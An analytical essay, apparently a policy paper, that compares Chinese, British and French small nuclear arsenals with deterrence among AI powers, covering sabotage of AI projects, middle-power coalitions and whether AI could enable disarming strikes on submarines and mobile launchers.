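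Wu's evidence shows what officials believed, but it is harder to show that the belief prevented an attack. The Soviet Union held back in 1969 even though it had no Chinese nuclear retaliation to fear. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov reportedly said the next year that even a limited nuclear strike would lead to endless guerrilla warfare, so China's size and population were part of the deterrent. The United States was seeking better relations with China by the time the DF-3 entered service, and no Chinese missile could reach the American mainland until 1981.

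Scholars also disagree about what China's leaders intended. Mao reportedly said in 1967 that once he had six atomic bombs, nobody could bomb his cities. Deng Xiaoping told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that anyone who tried to destroy China would "suffer some retaliation". Fravel and Medeiros call this a strategy of assured retaliation, in which a few surviving weapons are enough. Wu objects that the leaders accepted *uncertain* retaliation when they chose tighter political control instead of putting the missiles on alert with their warheads attached. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Fravel and Medeiros concede that neither Mao nor Deng defined how many weapons had to survive or how much damage would deter.

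Some of the restraint was involuntary. The Cultural Revolution closed the military academies, and nobody was willing to question Mao's views. The armed forces began serious work on nuclear doctrine only in the mid-1980s, about twenty years after the first test.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) later used a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate how well China could have retaliated against a Soviet attack in 1984 and against American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's retaliation "has been and remains far from assured". China's missile force went on combat duty in 1984, which Wu takes as the sign that its leaders had become confident, so they evidently did not need to be sure that China could retaliate. In a talk summarised by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), Wu added that the United States was very unlikely to push China's deterrent below its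 2010 level. A former Chinese colonel quoted in ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back* was more confident, saying that China could now retaliate after a first strike. He also mentioned American assessments, without identifying them, that just one Chinese warhead would survive such a strike and reach the United States.

### Twenty launchers

According to Fravel and Medeiros, China had about twenty intercontinental missiles by the mid-to-late 1990s. If an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.90²⁰, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent per launcher, it would be about 82 per cent. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much protection 20 launchers can give and how quickly a small force becomes vulnerable as an attacker improves.

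| Launchers | None survives at 0.90 each | None survives at 0.95 each | None survives at 0.99 each |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

An 82 per cent chance of complete success may still be too low to justify an attack. Suppose the attacker's leaders count disarming China as a gain of 1 and any retaliation as a loss of 10. With a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, their expected loss is 1.8, which is more than the gain. They would need a chance of about 0.995 per launcher for the gain to outweigh the loss. They might accept much worse odds if they expected China to attack them anyway.

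Two attackers together can reach a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher without better technology. If the United States and the Soviet Union had searched independently, and each had been able to destroy 90 per cent of the launchers, only one launcher in a hundred would have escaped both, and the chance that none survived would have risen from 12 to 82 per cent. This is one reason to think Khrushchev's refusal to act with Kennedy mattered to China's later safety as well as to its first bomb.

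Missile defence has a similar effect. If interceptors stop 80 per cent of the missiles that survive, each launcher has a 2 per cent chance of surviving and getting its missile through, and the chance that none of the 20 does so is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. A defence that would be hopeless against a thousand incoming missiles can therefore undermine a force expected to launch only two.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. An attacker uses one network of satellites and radars to look for all the launchers, so a new method of finding one would probably find many. The launchers also depend on the same leaders for orders. Fravel and Medeiros note that China relied mainly on radio equipment that a first strike could disable, so surviving missiles might never receive an order to fire.

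Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of such a shared failure, which makes every launcher useless. In the other 80 per cent of cases the attacker destroys each launcher independently with probability 0.875, so the average is still 0.90. The chance that no launcher can retaliate is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.875²⁰,

or about 26 per cent instead of 12. If all 20 launchers always shared the same fate, the attacker would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping retaliation and a 10 per cent chance of facing the entire force. Whether that is more tempting depends on whether its leaders fear one missile nearly as much as twenty.

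### Why China began to build up

In 2015 the Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* predicted that China would expand its arsenal only modestly. Six years later, satellite images revealed three silo fields in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia (Wieninger 2025, *China's Nuclear Rise*). Beijing has never officially explained the change, as discussed on the Center for Strategic and International Studies podcast *China's Expanding Nuclear Capabilities*, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what China builds and what its experts write.

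American missile defence is the oldest explanation for the silos. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reported that China officially supported a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, but that worry about American defences had weakened its support. China's leaders may have wanted to keep the option of making more plutonium. The report is good evidence that the concern came before the silos. But missile defence does not explain when China built them, because the United States had been installing interceptors since 2004.

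A second explanation for China's build-up is that precise conventional weapons could destroy Chinese launchers without the attacker having to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham and Fravel warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015) that these weapons and missile defences together might push China towards a larger force or towards launching on warning, and China has since moved in both directions. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* cites Israel's attack on Iran's missiles and Ukraine's attacks on Russian bombers as signs of how vulnerable such forces have become. Those attacks came too late to explain why the build-up started, but they may help explain why it continues.

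Silos cannot move, which makes them an odd answer to precise weapons. CSIS argues that they leave China more vulnerable to a disarming strike than one would expect from its number of missiles. They make more sense if China intends to launch before an attack arrives. Launching early is one of Wu's four routes to assured retaliation, and expanding the arsenal is another, but Wu considered launching on warning dangerous because of false alarms. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) judged the risk of a conventional war accidentally turning nuclear to be extremely low if both sides took precautions, but that was before China practised launching several silo missiles in quick succession in 2024.

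Hiim, Fravel and Trøan find in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* that as China's conventional forces grew stronger and the United States developed lower-yield nuclear weapons, Chinese experts worried more that Washington would use a few nuclear weapons in a regional war. An attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of China's weapons deters an attempt to disarm China, but a limited strike leaves most of the arsenal intact. China would then have to decide whether to retaliate, which is easier with a larger arsenal because the next American strike might destroy a small one.

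Status is harder to measure. Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, contrasts political motives with technical ones and reports that Chinese officials want China and the United States to stabilise their political relationship before they discuss nuclear weapons. This position stems from an old grievance. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote Chinese experts who distrusted the United States because it would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can devastate the other. With enough warheads, China would no longer need an answer from the United States. Similarly, Mao said in 1958 that others would say a country without the bomb did not count.

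Some American analysts think the aim is coercion over Taiwan. Ellis (2025), in *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China*, accepts that China's posture looked purely defensive for its first few decades but finds the changes since the late 2010s alarming, including China's new ability to deliver nuclear weapons from land, sea and air. Saunders and Logan, in *The Implications of the PLA's Nuclear Expansion and Modernization*, expect the build-up to reduce the risk that a conventional war would escalate, which would make the local balance of conventional forces more important. That would help China if it was stronger near Taiwan. But the build-up would have this effect even if China's government wanted only to survive an attack, so the effect does not show that the aim is coercion.

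The available evidence favours survivability as the reason China began expanding its arsenal. Chinese experts were worrying about it well before the silos appeared, and the new force corrects weaknesses that Wu had described. The size of the expansion is harder to explain this way. The Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program* cautions that the visible changes do not show what arsenal China ultimately wants. China's leaders may also have found new uses for a force they first enlarged to help it survive an attack.

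### What could survive an attack on AI

An AI counterpart to the hidden missile would have to survive an attack and then make the attacker regret it. The obvious candidates are dispersed data centres, hidden copies of trained models and spare chips.

| Asset | How it might survive | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile | Hiding and moving | Destroy a city |
| Dispersed data centres | The attacker misses some sites | Run models and train new ones slowly |
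| Hidden model copies | Small, cheap and easy to duplicate | Nothing without chips and power |
| Spare chips | Storage in unmarked buildings | Run a surviving copy, once installed |

Copies of a trained AI model survive an attack most easily, because a model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a state hides 500 copies and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is still above 99 per cent.

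Copying an AI system creates a risk that adding missiles doesn't, because a thief who steals one copy has the whole system rather than a single weapon. If each of the 500 copies has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, at least one theft is almost certain. Encryption could reduce this risk, but the owner would also have to protect the keys, and losing them would disable every copy at once.

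A surviving copy of a model also needs hardware to run on. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a few surviving servers might be enough for a cyberattack. Training a new system to catch up with rivals would take far more. Suppose a state needs 100 days to train a new system with all its chips, and an attack leaves it with 5 per cent of them. The same training would then take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, even if the remaining chips worked together perfectly.

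Dispersed data centres have a similar weakness. Two surviving missiles out of 20 can still destroy two cities, but an owner left with two of 20 equal data centres has lost nine-tenths of its computing power and is far behind a rival that lost none. Large sites are also difficult to hide because they use so much electricity. Spare chips are easier to conceal, but they earn nothing in storage and newer models soon outclass them, whereas a well-maintained old warhead keeps its destructive power.

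These differences are strong reasons to think that AI has no true second strike. AI systems used in cyberattacks have to defeat a rival's defences, which the rival may have strengthened with better AI. This makes them more like Waltz's battleships, which had to defeat one another, than like missiles, which do not. A year-old copy could be as outdated as the ships that preceded the *Dreadnought*. A rival that has already built superintelligence might also find the copies, block their attacks, or gain so much power that the damage no longer matters to it.

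Governments could instead retaliate with something other than AI. A nuclear power whose data centres were attacked would still have its nuclear weapons, provided that AI had not helped the attacker find their launchers. Relying on these weapons is probably the best option for states that have them, though a threat to use them is much less believable over a destroyed data centre than over a destroyed city. A middle AI power without nuclear weapons could plant malicious software in a rival's power grid beforehand, so that it could retaliate without its own data centres, but the rival might find and remove the software.

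With three or more AI powers, a copy of a model that survives sabotage might be useful in another country. If state A sabotaged state B, B could give its best model to C, a rival of A that has chips. A would then have removed one competitor but strengthened another. B would need little computing power to carry out this threat, and the transfer could be finished within hours. The threat is weak if C already has an equally good model, and carrying it out would leave B facing a stronger C. If B published the model instead, criminals and hostile states could use it too.

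Spare chips and backups could also deter without any retaliation, by reducing what the attacker gains. A saboteur that expects to delay a project by two years may accept a serious risk of war, but it has less reason to do so for a delay of two months. They would make a crisis more stable, but they would also weaken MAIM, as other kinds of resilience do.

None of these replies fully addresses the case in which a rival reaches superintelligence first. They can make sabotage less attractive, but that rival may never need to sabotage anyone. Nuclear deterrence has no equivalent gap, because a state with a better arsenal can still lose its cities.

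An attacker might still hold back if it were unsure how much its target could do with the AI systems that survived. But American analysts in the 1970s could count China's DF-3 missiles, and they assumed that Chinese crews could fire them. A rival cannot count hidden copies of an AI model, and it may not know whether their owner has enough chips to run them. It could assume the worst, as the Americans did, or it could assume that nothing important would survive. To make a rival doubt that an attack would succeed, a government would have to reveal some of its reserves, which would also help the rival look for the rest.

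## Britain and France: small arsenals and the middle AI powers

Missile submarines partly solve this problem, because a government can show that it has them without showing where they are. Britain has kept at least one on patrol since 1969 and France since 1972. Neither country could match the Soviet arsenal, so each had to argue that a much smaller one would be enough, and middle AI powers are in a similar position.

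### Britain and the Moscow criterion

During the Cold War, British planners wanted a force that could destroy Moscow without American help. They reasoned that the leaders of such a centralised state would not trade their capital for anything they could gain from Britain. This standard, known as the Moscow criterion, required few weapons, but it committed Britain to attacking the best-defended city in the Soviet Union.

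The Soviets began installing interceptors around Moscow in the 1960s, and the ABM Treaty let them have 100 there. A British submarine carried 16 Polaris missiles with three warheads each. If only one submarine was at sea, it could launch 48 warheads, and the Soviets could aim two interceptors at each.

Britain responded with a programme called Chevaline, which replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys and hardened the other two against nearby nuclear explosions. Suppose each missile presented 20 objects that Soviet radar could not tell apart, and each interceptor destroyed one. The defenders would destroy 100 of the 320 objects but only about ten of the 32 real warheads, so about 22 would get through. Ministers did not tell Parliament about Chevaline until January 1980, by which time its cost had risen from an early estimate of £175 million to about £1 billion, partly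 because of inflation. It entered service in 1982, after the government had already decided to replace Polaris with Trident.

Officials did consider easier standards. A secret 1978 study included an option to devastate Leningrad and about nine other large cities, which lacked Moscow's defences. That might have deterred the Soviet Union just as well, but officials could not be sure what Soviet leaders valued most.

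Britain also had to explain why it needed its own force when the United States already protected it. Under the Nassau agreement of 1962, the United States sold it Polaris missiles, and Britain assigned the force to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. The government's main argument, set out publicly in 1980, was that a Soviet leader might gamble that an American president would not risk American cities for Europe, but would then have to make the same gamble about the British prime minister. In this argument, Britain is a second centre of decision inside NATO, and the alliance applies the same idea to France. *La dissuasion nucléaire française*, a 2026 brochure from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, quotes NATO statements of 1974 and 2016 that credit both forces with a deterrent role of their own.

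Suppose Moscow thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Poland, and a 20 per cent chance each for Britain and France. If the three decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 68 per cent.

If Britain and France acted only when the United States did, the chance would stay at 50 per cent. The extra 18 percentage points come entirely from cases in which Britain or France acts after the United States has refused, which is when acting would be most dangerous for them.

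### France and proportional deterrence

Pierre Gallois, a French air force general, argued in a 1960 book that a nuclear force only has to threaten more damage than its owner is worth to an attacker. He called this proportional deterrence. If V is the value of the prize, r the chance of retaliation and D the damage it would do, an attack pays only if

V > rD.

Suppose defeating France is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, defeating the United States is worth 50, and the chance of retaliation is one half in both cases. To deter an attack, France then has to threaten damage of 20 and the United States damage of 100. French strategists called this deterrence of the strong by the weak.

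The argument has two weak points. Defeating France might have given the Soviet Union the rest of western Europe, so the prize could have been worth much more than France. A weaker country may also be less likely to retaliate, since it has more to fear from the next strike.

French governments still reason much as Gallois did. The Ministry of the Armed Forces rejects parity and aims for an arsenal large enough to do unacceptable damage in any plausible scenario. In a speech at the Île Longue submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), Macron put the firepower of one French submarine at nearly a thousand times that of the first atomic bombs. The warhead figures below are Kristensen and Korda's, and most details about French forces come from the Associated Press's *As Macron sets out his nuclear doctrine, a look at France's capability*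 (2026).

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile, January 2026 | 225 warheads | 290 warheads |
| Missile submarines | 4 | 4 |
| Always at least one at sea | Since 1969 | Since 1972 |
| Submarine missile | Trident, American-made | M51, French-made |
| Own air-launched nuclear weapons | None | Cruise missiles on Rafale jets |
| Who can order their use | Prime minister | President |
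| NATO nuclear planning | Takes part | Does not take part |

France also has an option between doing nothing and destroying cities. If a state misjudged France's vital interests and attacked them, the president could order a single nuclear strike as a final warning. The strike would be meant to make the attacker stop, not to gain a military advantage. The ministry describes the warning as optional and says France would not repeat it. The air-launched missile, with a range of about 500 kilometres, is designed for this purpose.

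A threat to fire once is easier to believe than a threat to begin an all-out nuclear war. But the attacker might answer with one strike of its own, and France would then have to give in or start the larger war.

### Dependence and the threat of suicide

Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but draws its Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the United States. Only the prime minister can authorise the use of the British force. In *Lancaster House 2.0*, a statement to Parliament as defence secretary, Healey (2025) calls the force fully operationally independent, though committed to the defence of NATO. *France’s Nuclear Forces Bring In Neighbors to Keep Russia in Check*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, describes it as reliant on American-made platforms and, misleadingly, as under NATO command.

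An American president could not veto a British launch but could stop the United States from servicing Britain's missiles. The Trident Commission, a cross-party inquiry, judged in 2014 that the British force would probably last for months rather than years without American cooperation. In June 2025 Britain became more dependent by announcing that it would buy F-35A aircraft and join the NATO mission that uses American nuclear bombs. France is much more independent, though its weapons scientists received secret American advice in the 1970s. Depending on the United States was tolerable while all three countries had the same main enemy.

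The other standing objection is that retaliation would be suicidal. In 1962 McNamara called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive and lacking in credibility. The Soviet Union could have destroyed Britain or France in reply to any strike, so Soviet leaders might have doubted that either country would launch one.

This objection is weak if an attack has already destroyed the country, because its leaders then have little left to lose. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if the government has been wiped out, and no adversary can know whether the letters order retaliation. The objection is much stronger if the attack is limited or falls on an ally. De Gaulle raised it in 1961, when he asked President Kennedy whether the United States would sacrifice New York to save Paris and got no reply. France's neighbours can now ask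 whether France would sacrifice Paris to save Warsaw.

### Coordination and forward deterrence

In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic while both were on patrol. The two navies had kept their patrols secret even from each other. In July 2025, in the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), the two countries described their forces as independent but able to be coordinated, and agreed that both would respond to any extreme threat to Europe. IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025) notes that Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with anyone except the United States, and France had never done so with anyone.

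A joint steering group first met in December 2025. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, its remit could include submarine patrols and decisions about readiness. PISM's *France, UK to Coordinate on Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the promise of a response does not make nuclear use automatic. Coordination could put more submarines at sea in a crisis, but it might also make the two countries' decisions less independent of each other. If London and Paris always made the same decision in the earlier example, with a 20 per cent chance of responding, the overall chance of a nuclear response would be 60 per cent instead of 68.

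Macron went further in his March 2026 speech. He ordered the first increase in French warheads since at least 1992 and said France would stop publishing the total. His reasons included better missile defences, the rise of regional powers and the possibility that adversaries might coordinate. He wants France to be able to do irreparable damage to "any combination of adversaries". State B faced the same problem in the opening example.

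The Atlantic Council's *What Macron’s changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* calls the increase a significant departure from sufficiency. The French government denies this, and Gallois's formula partly supports the denial, because a country needs more warheads if enemy defences will stop more of them. But France has decided to hide the numbers, so outsiders can no longer check whether the increase is as modest as that argument implies. In Associated Press' *Inside Macron’s new deterrence strategy* (2026), the French nuclear specialist Héloïse Fayet criticises that decision. Marc Finaud, of the French disarmament group IDN, sees the whole speech as a retreat from French tradition and thinks it makes nuclear use more likely.

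Under what Macron calls forward deterrence, France could temporarily send nuclear-armed Rafales to allied countries, giving an attacker more bases to find and destroy. Allies can join French nuclear exercises and would contribute early warning, air defence and long-range conventional missiles, but they have no part in planning or deciding the use of nuclear weapons. Macron also refused to give a strict guarantee, arguing that one would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce an adversary's uncertainty. Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) identifies another purpose, discouraging European countries from building their own nuclear weapons.

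Ten countries have joined, including Britain, Germany, Poland and Finland. Italy declined, and the three Baltic states, which are the most exposed to Russia, do not take part. France deals with each partner through a separate steering group, so defence officials phone one another to compare what France has told each of them.

Extra centres of decision could deter an enemy or confuse it. Macron's adviser Xavier Chatel welcomes the "new complication" for Russia. Stokes (2026), in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, warns of fragmented signals and friction over bases unless Paris coordinates with its NATO allies. They describe different kinds of uncertainty. Doubt about whether France would retaliate can deter an attack. But if French Rafale jets landed in Poland during a crisis, Moscow might not know whether Paris was reassuring an ally or preparing a warning strike, and that doubt could make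 Moscow fire first.

The scheme also depends on the United States and on who wins the French presidential election in spring 2027. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concludes that the scheme can succeed only if American protection through NATO continues. Marine Le Pen's party leads the presidential polls. The party has implicitly endorsed forward deterrence, but Bruno Tertrais, a French nuclear expert, thinks a president from her party would be less credible to Russia and to allies.

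### Domestic AI and the power to deny inputs

A middle AI power would be harder to ignore if it had enough AI of its own to avoid coercion, controlled something the leading powers need, and declared a threshold beyond which it would act against a dangerous project. Most governments have so far concentrated on their own AI.

In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the case alarmed European governments that depend on American software. A country that relied on foreign AI for its hospitals, banks and armed forces would have much more to lose. To resist pressure, it would need systems good enough to keep these running, a far lower standard than matching the leading AI powers. Chatham House finds governments increasingly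 willing to accept higher costs and less mature technology for this kind of independence, and expects Washington and Beijing to defend their own companies' market positions.

The European Union plans several "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. In September 2025 ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral, France's leading AI company. These efforts look like France's decision to build its own nuclear arsenal, except that Mistral still depends on American chips. Britain relies more on the United States, as it does for its Trident missiles. Microsoft alone announced that month that it would invest $30 billion in Britain by 2028.

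A country that rents AI is more exposed to losing access than one that shares a pool of missiles. A Trident missile already aboard a British submarine would keep working for some time after a quarrel with the United States, whereas a company can cut off access to an AI model in minutes. A government can reduce this risk by keeping chips and copies of good open models on its own territory. That would protect public services, but it would not stop another state from building superintelligence.

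Control over inputs gives middle powers more influence on the leaders. ASML needs German mirrors and lasers as well as Dutch engineering, so a European coalition could stop new machines from reaching the factories that make American companies' chips. The effect would be slow. If a leader expected to double its computing power in a year, even a complete halt to new chips would leave it with its current computing power, half of what it expected. That might be enough to finish a project already near superintelligence. The United States could also retaliate by withholding ASML's light sources, which come from San Diego. The Netherlands already withholds its most advanced machines from China, so it has little left to threaten China with.

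At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies.

### A threshold declared by several states

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence would make such a coalition an enforcer. It extends MAIM, the regime of deterrence by sabotage, to be led by France, the United Kingdom and the EU, or by any other willing group. The coalition could start with just Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, then add countries such as Canada, Japan and South Korea, and eventually the United States and China.

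Its members would first run a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The long-term aim is an international organisation that holds most of the world's frontier computing power at a few monitored sites far from cities. Its early structure would resemble the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put industries its members had used for war under a strong executive. The organisation would develop safe AI and could cut off members that broke the rules, first from the best models. Member states would keep two checks on the organisation. A minority, perhaps 30 per cent, could shut down computing sites remotely, and in an extreme case a single state could attack one with missiles.

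Until that organisation exists, the coalition would warn that certain projects outside a cooperative framework, such as building AI that can fully automate AI research, threaten everyone. It would leave the exact limits vague, as France does with its vital interests, and name no country. If a state ignored the warning, the coalition would begin with trade restrictions and then move up an escalation ladder like MAIM's, though missile strikes would never be automatic. France would meanwhile make its nuclear force harder to destroy, perhaps by adding land-based missiles on mobile launchers in several European countries.

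A single threshold for the whole coalition would improve on separate ones. In the earlier illustration, replacing three thresholds with one would let a developer get halfway to superintelligence on average, instead of a quarter of the way.

The remote shutdown also compares well with unilateral sabotage. Suppose the organisation has ten members, any three can shut down a site, and each has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one. If they judge independently, there is about a 1 per cent chance that three or more will make this mistake. If the project is dangerous and each member has a 40 per cent chance of missing the danger, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least three will notice it. But the proposal loses much of this advantage by letting states strike alone. If two members had suitable missiles and acted on their own judgement, the chance of a needless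 attack would be almost 10 per cent.

The transition is the weakest part of the proposal. It relies on French engineers at the leading AI companies to warn Paris of a breakthrough, though a company that feared sabotage could restrict what they saw. It also assumes a coalition would respond in time, but even supporters doubt France would act before AI had automated much of AI research. The EU has no missiles or nuclear weapons and would depend on Paris and London to carry out the final threat. The proposal's author is unsure whether the strategy would do more good than harm.

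If broad cooperation fails, the fallback is for the United States and other democracies to lead a project that would pause when AI began to automate AI research. This would suit Britain better than threatening its closest ally, but a large Western lead could push China towards sabotage.

### Whether a nuclear force amounts to a veto

Trade restrictions and covert cyber operations are the most believable threats Britain and France could make, because they carry little risk of war. These measures might delay an AI project by months. A British operation against an American project is still hard to imagine, since Britain relies on the United States for intelligence as well as missiles.

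Britain and France would find it difficult even to carry out an open attack on a data centre. France's naval cruise missiles have a range of about 1,000 kilometres, and Britain's longer-range Tomahawks come from the United States. Either country would have to send a ship or submarine close to the American or Chinese coast, and many data centres are far inland. A ballistic missile could reach them, but nobody watching the launch could tell whether it carried a nuclear warhead. This leaves a large gap in the planned escalation between sabotage and a strike that might start a nuclear war.

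Supporters of the proposal argue that the United States would not answer a French conventional strike with nuclear weapons, since Russia has not used them in response to Ukrainian strikes. But Ukraine was already fighting an invasion, while France would be starting a war. Supporters also believe that French nuclear weapons could kill about a fifth of the American population, which would discourage nuclear retaliation. That threat would not stop the United States from responding with its much larger conventional forces.

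A simple calculation shows how frightened a French president would have to be. Let q be the chance that a foreign AI project ruins France if nobody stops it, s the chance that an attack stops the project, and r the chance that the attack brings ruinous retaliation. If both kinds of ruin are equally bad, attacking is better than waiting only if

r < qs / (1 − q(1 − s)).

If q is 30 per cent and s is one half, the president should attack only if the chance of ruinous retaliation is below about 18 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, the limit falls to 2.6 per cent. The chance of ruinous retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States or China would almost certainly exceed both limits, so France could hardly make a credible nuclear threat against a project until France was nearly certain that the project would lead to ruin.

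French doctrine is also an obstacle. The Ministry of the Armed Forces rules out using nuclear weapons for coercion and reserves them for extreme cases of self-defence against a state. A company training an AI model is not obviously attacking anyone. Supporters reply that the coalition would be warning, not threatening, but the government receiving the message would probably not see the difference. France has never defined its vital interests, so a president could declare that superintelligence endangered them, but would be asking others to believe a claim that no French government had made before.

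British and French nuclear forces make it very risky for anyone to invade either country or destroy its cities, at least while the submarines stay hidden. This gives both countries some freedom to refuse demands, such as to hand over a company or join a leading AI power's bloc, but no general veto over foreign AI projects. The leading powers could still punish a refusal with tariffs or by cutting off chips and cloud services, and nuclear weapons are little help against either.

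## AI as a threat to several nuclear arsenals at once

British and French submarines protect their countries only while nobody can find them. Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea rely partly on mobile launchers, which also have to stay hidden. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that by the mid-2030s a state with a large lead in AI might be able to find and destroy both the submarines and the launchers. Waltz's case for small arsenals assumes that no state can launch a disarming attack, and such a lead could make that assumption false for several countries at once.

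*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, examines similar dangers among the United States, Russia and China. According to the study, the risk depends on what role humans keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. The dispute over disarming attacks is mostly about the last factor.

### What a disarming attack would cost

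Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do. It must stop the victim from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost simultaneously, and intercept any missiles that escape. Its leaders must also be willing to break the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He argues that cost, not physics, has prevented this so far. In his longer assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale writes that the satellites, interceptors and guidance systems rely on known technologies but are too expensive or too slow to deploy at the necessary scale.

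In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side building interceptors runs out of money first. If AI did most of the design work and paperwork, an interceptor might cost $100,000, and a state could afford to build more interceptors than its rival built missiles.

Pimpale's own figures don't support such a large fall. He expects AI to cut military costs about tenfold, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut looks optimistic. At the two American rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up between half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on production and launches, which include some office work but also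 welding and materials. He expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and documentation add to the bill. That is plausible, but those savings would have to be very large to reach tenfold.

Speed may matter more than cost. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on defence planning, notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. The paper warns that if AI accelerates science, a rival might find ways to defeat such a system faster than its owner could modify it. But the attacker also has to build and launch thousands of satellites, and its rivals would see the launches.

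### Finding launchers and submarines

Radar satellites can image mobile launchers at night and through cloud, and AI could sort through far more images than human analysts can. But radar cannot see into tunnels, and a launcher can drive away after a satellite has detected it. During the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but the attacker would still have to track every launcher continuously, and either strike very quickly or correct its missiles' aim in flight.

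The 2026 war between the United States and Iran gives some idea of how difficult a disarming nuclear attack would be. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), both sides used AI for targeting, and American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Iran then tried to fire hidden missiles before American drones found them. A conventional campaign can succeed by finding targets over several weeks, but a disarming nuclear attack has to find all the victim's weapons before the victim fires.

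Submarines are harder to find. Pimpale cites research showing that a moving submarine can leave a wake that satellite radar detects in certain conditions. Lasers on satellites might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. Better software can extract a faint signal from noise, but it cannot recover the laser light lost in seawater. If clear ocean water removes 2.5 per cent of the light in each metre, about one part in 25,000 survives a return trip to 200 metres. If murkier water removes 10 per cent per metre, less than one part in a billion billion survives.

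Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, so underwater drones would have to follow them. He thinks AI could steer the drones, but it would not solve their power problem, because a small battery-powered drone cannot keep up for long with a fast-moving nuclear submarine. Radio waves also barely penetrate seawater, so a submerged drone would struggle to report its target's position.

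These limits make it unlikely that anyone could destroy every submarine at once, but a government could lose faith in its submarines well before that became possible. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged missile submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence that it can retaliate.

### Disrupting command and stopping the survivors

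An attacker might try to stop the order to retaliate rather than the weapons themselves. Shanahan, a retired American general, describes a nuclear command system that monitors the situation, helps leaders decide and transmits their orders. AI that finds software flaws could threaten each of these functions. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but says an attacker might confuse or delay it.

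The attacker could not rehearse on the real network, and it would have to defeat every backup channel at once. Even if it cut communications, precautions such as the prime minister's letters aboard British submarines could still allow retaliation. A partial failure could be the worst result for both sides, because a government that suddenly lost contact with its missiles might conclude that an attack had begun.

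Pimpale proposes tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that escaped, like the Brilliant Pebbles system that the United States considered in the 1980s and abandoned because of its cost. An interceptor in low orbit can reach a given missile field for only a few minutes at a time. If one in 500 is in reach at any moment (an invented figure), 20,000 interceptors would put 40 over the field. They might stop 40 missiles launched together, but not 300. The victim could also shoot down some of the interceptors beforehand.

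Pimpale addresses the nuclear taboo by arguing that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads. An attack on silos might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which he considers within the range of wars that states are willing to start. He treats the taboo as depending on the number of deaths, but leaders may also fear what other countries would do once someone had broken it.

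### AI as a help to the side that hides

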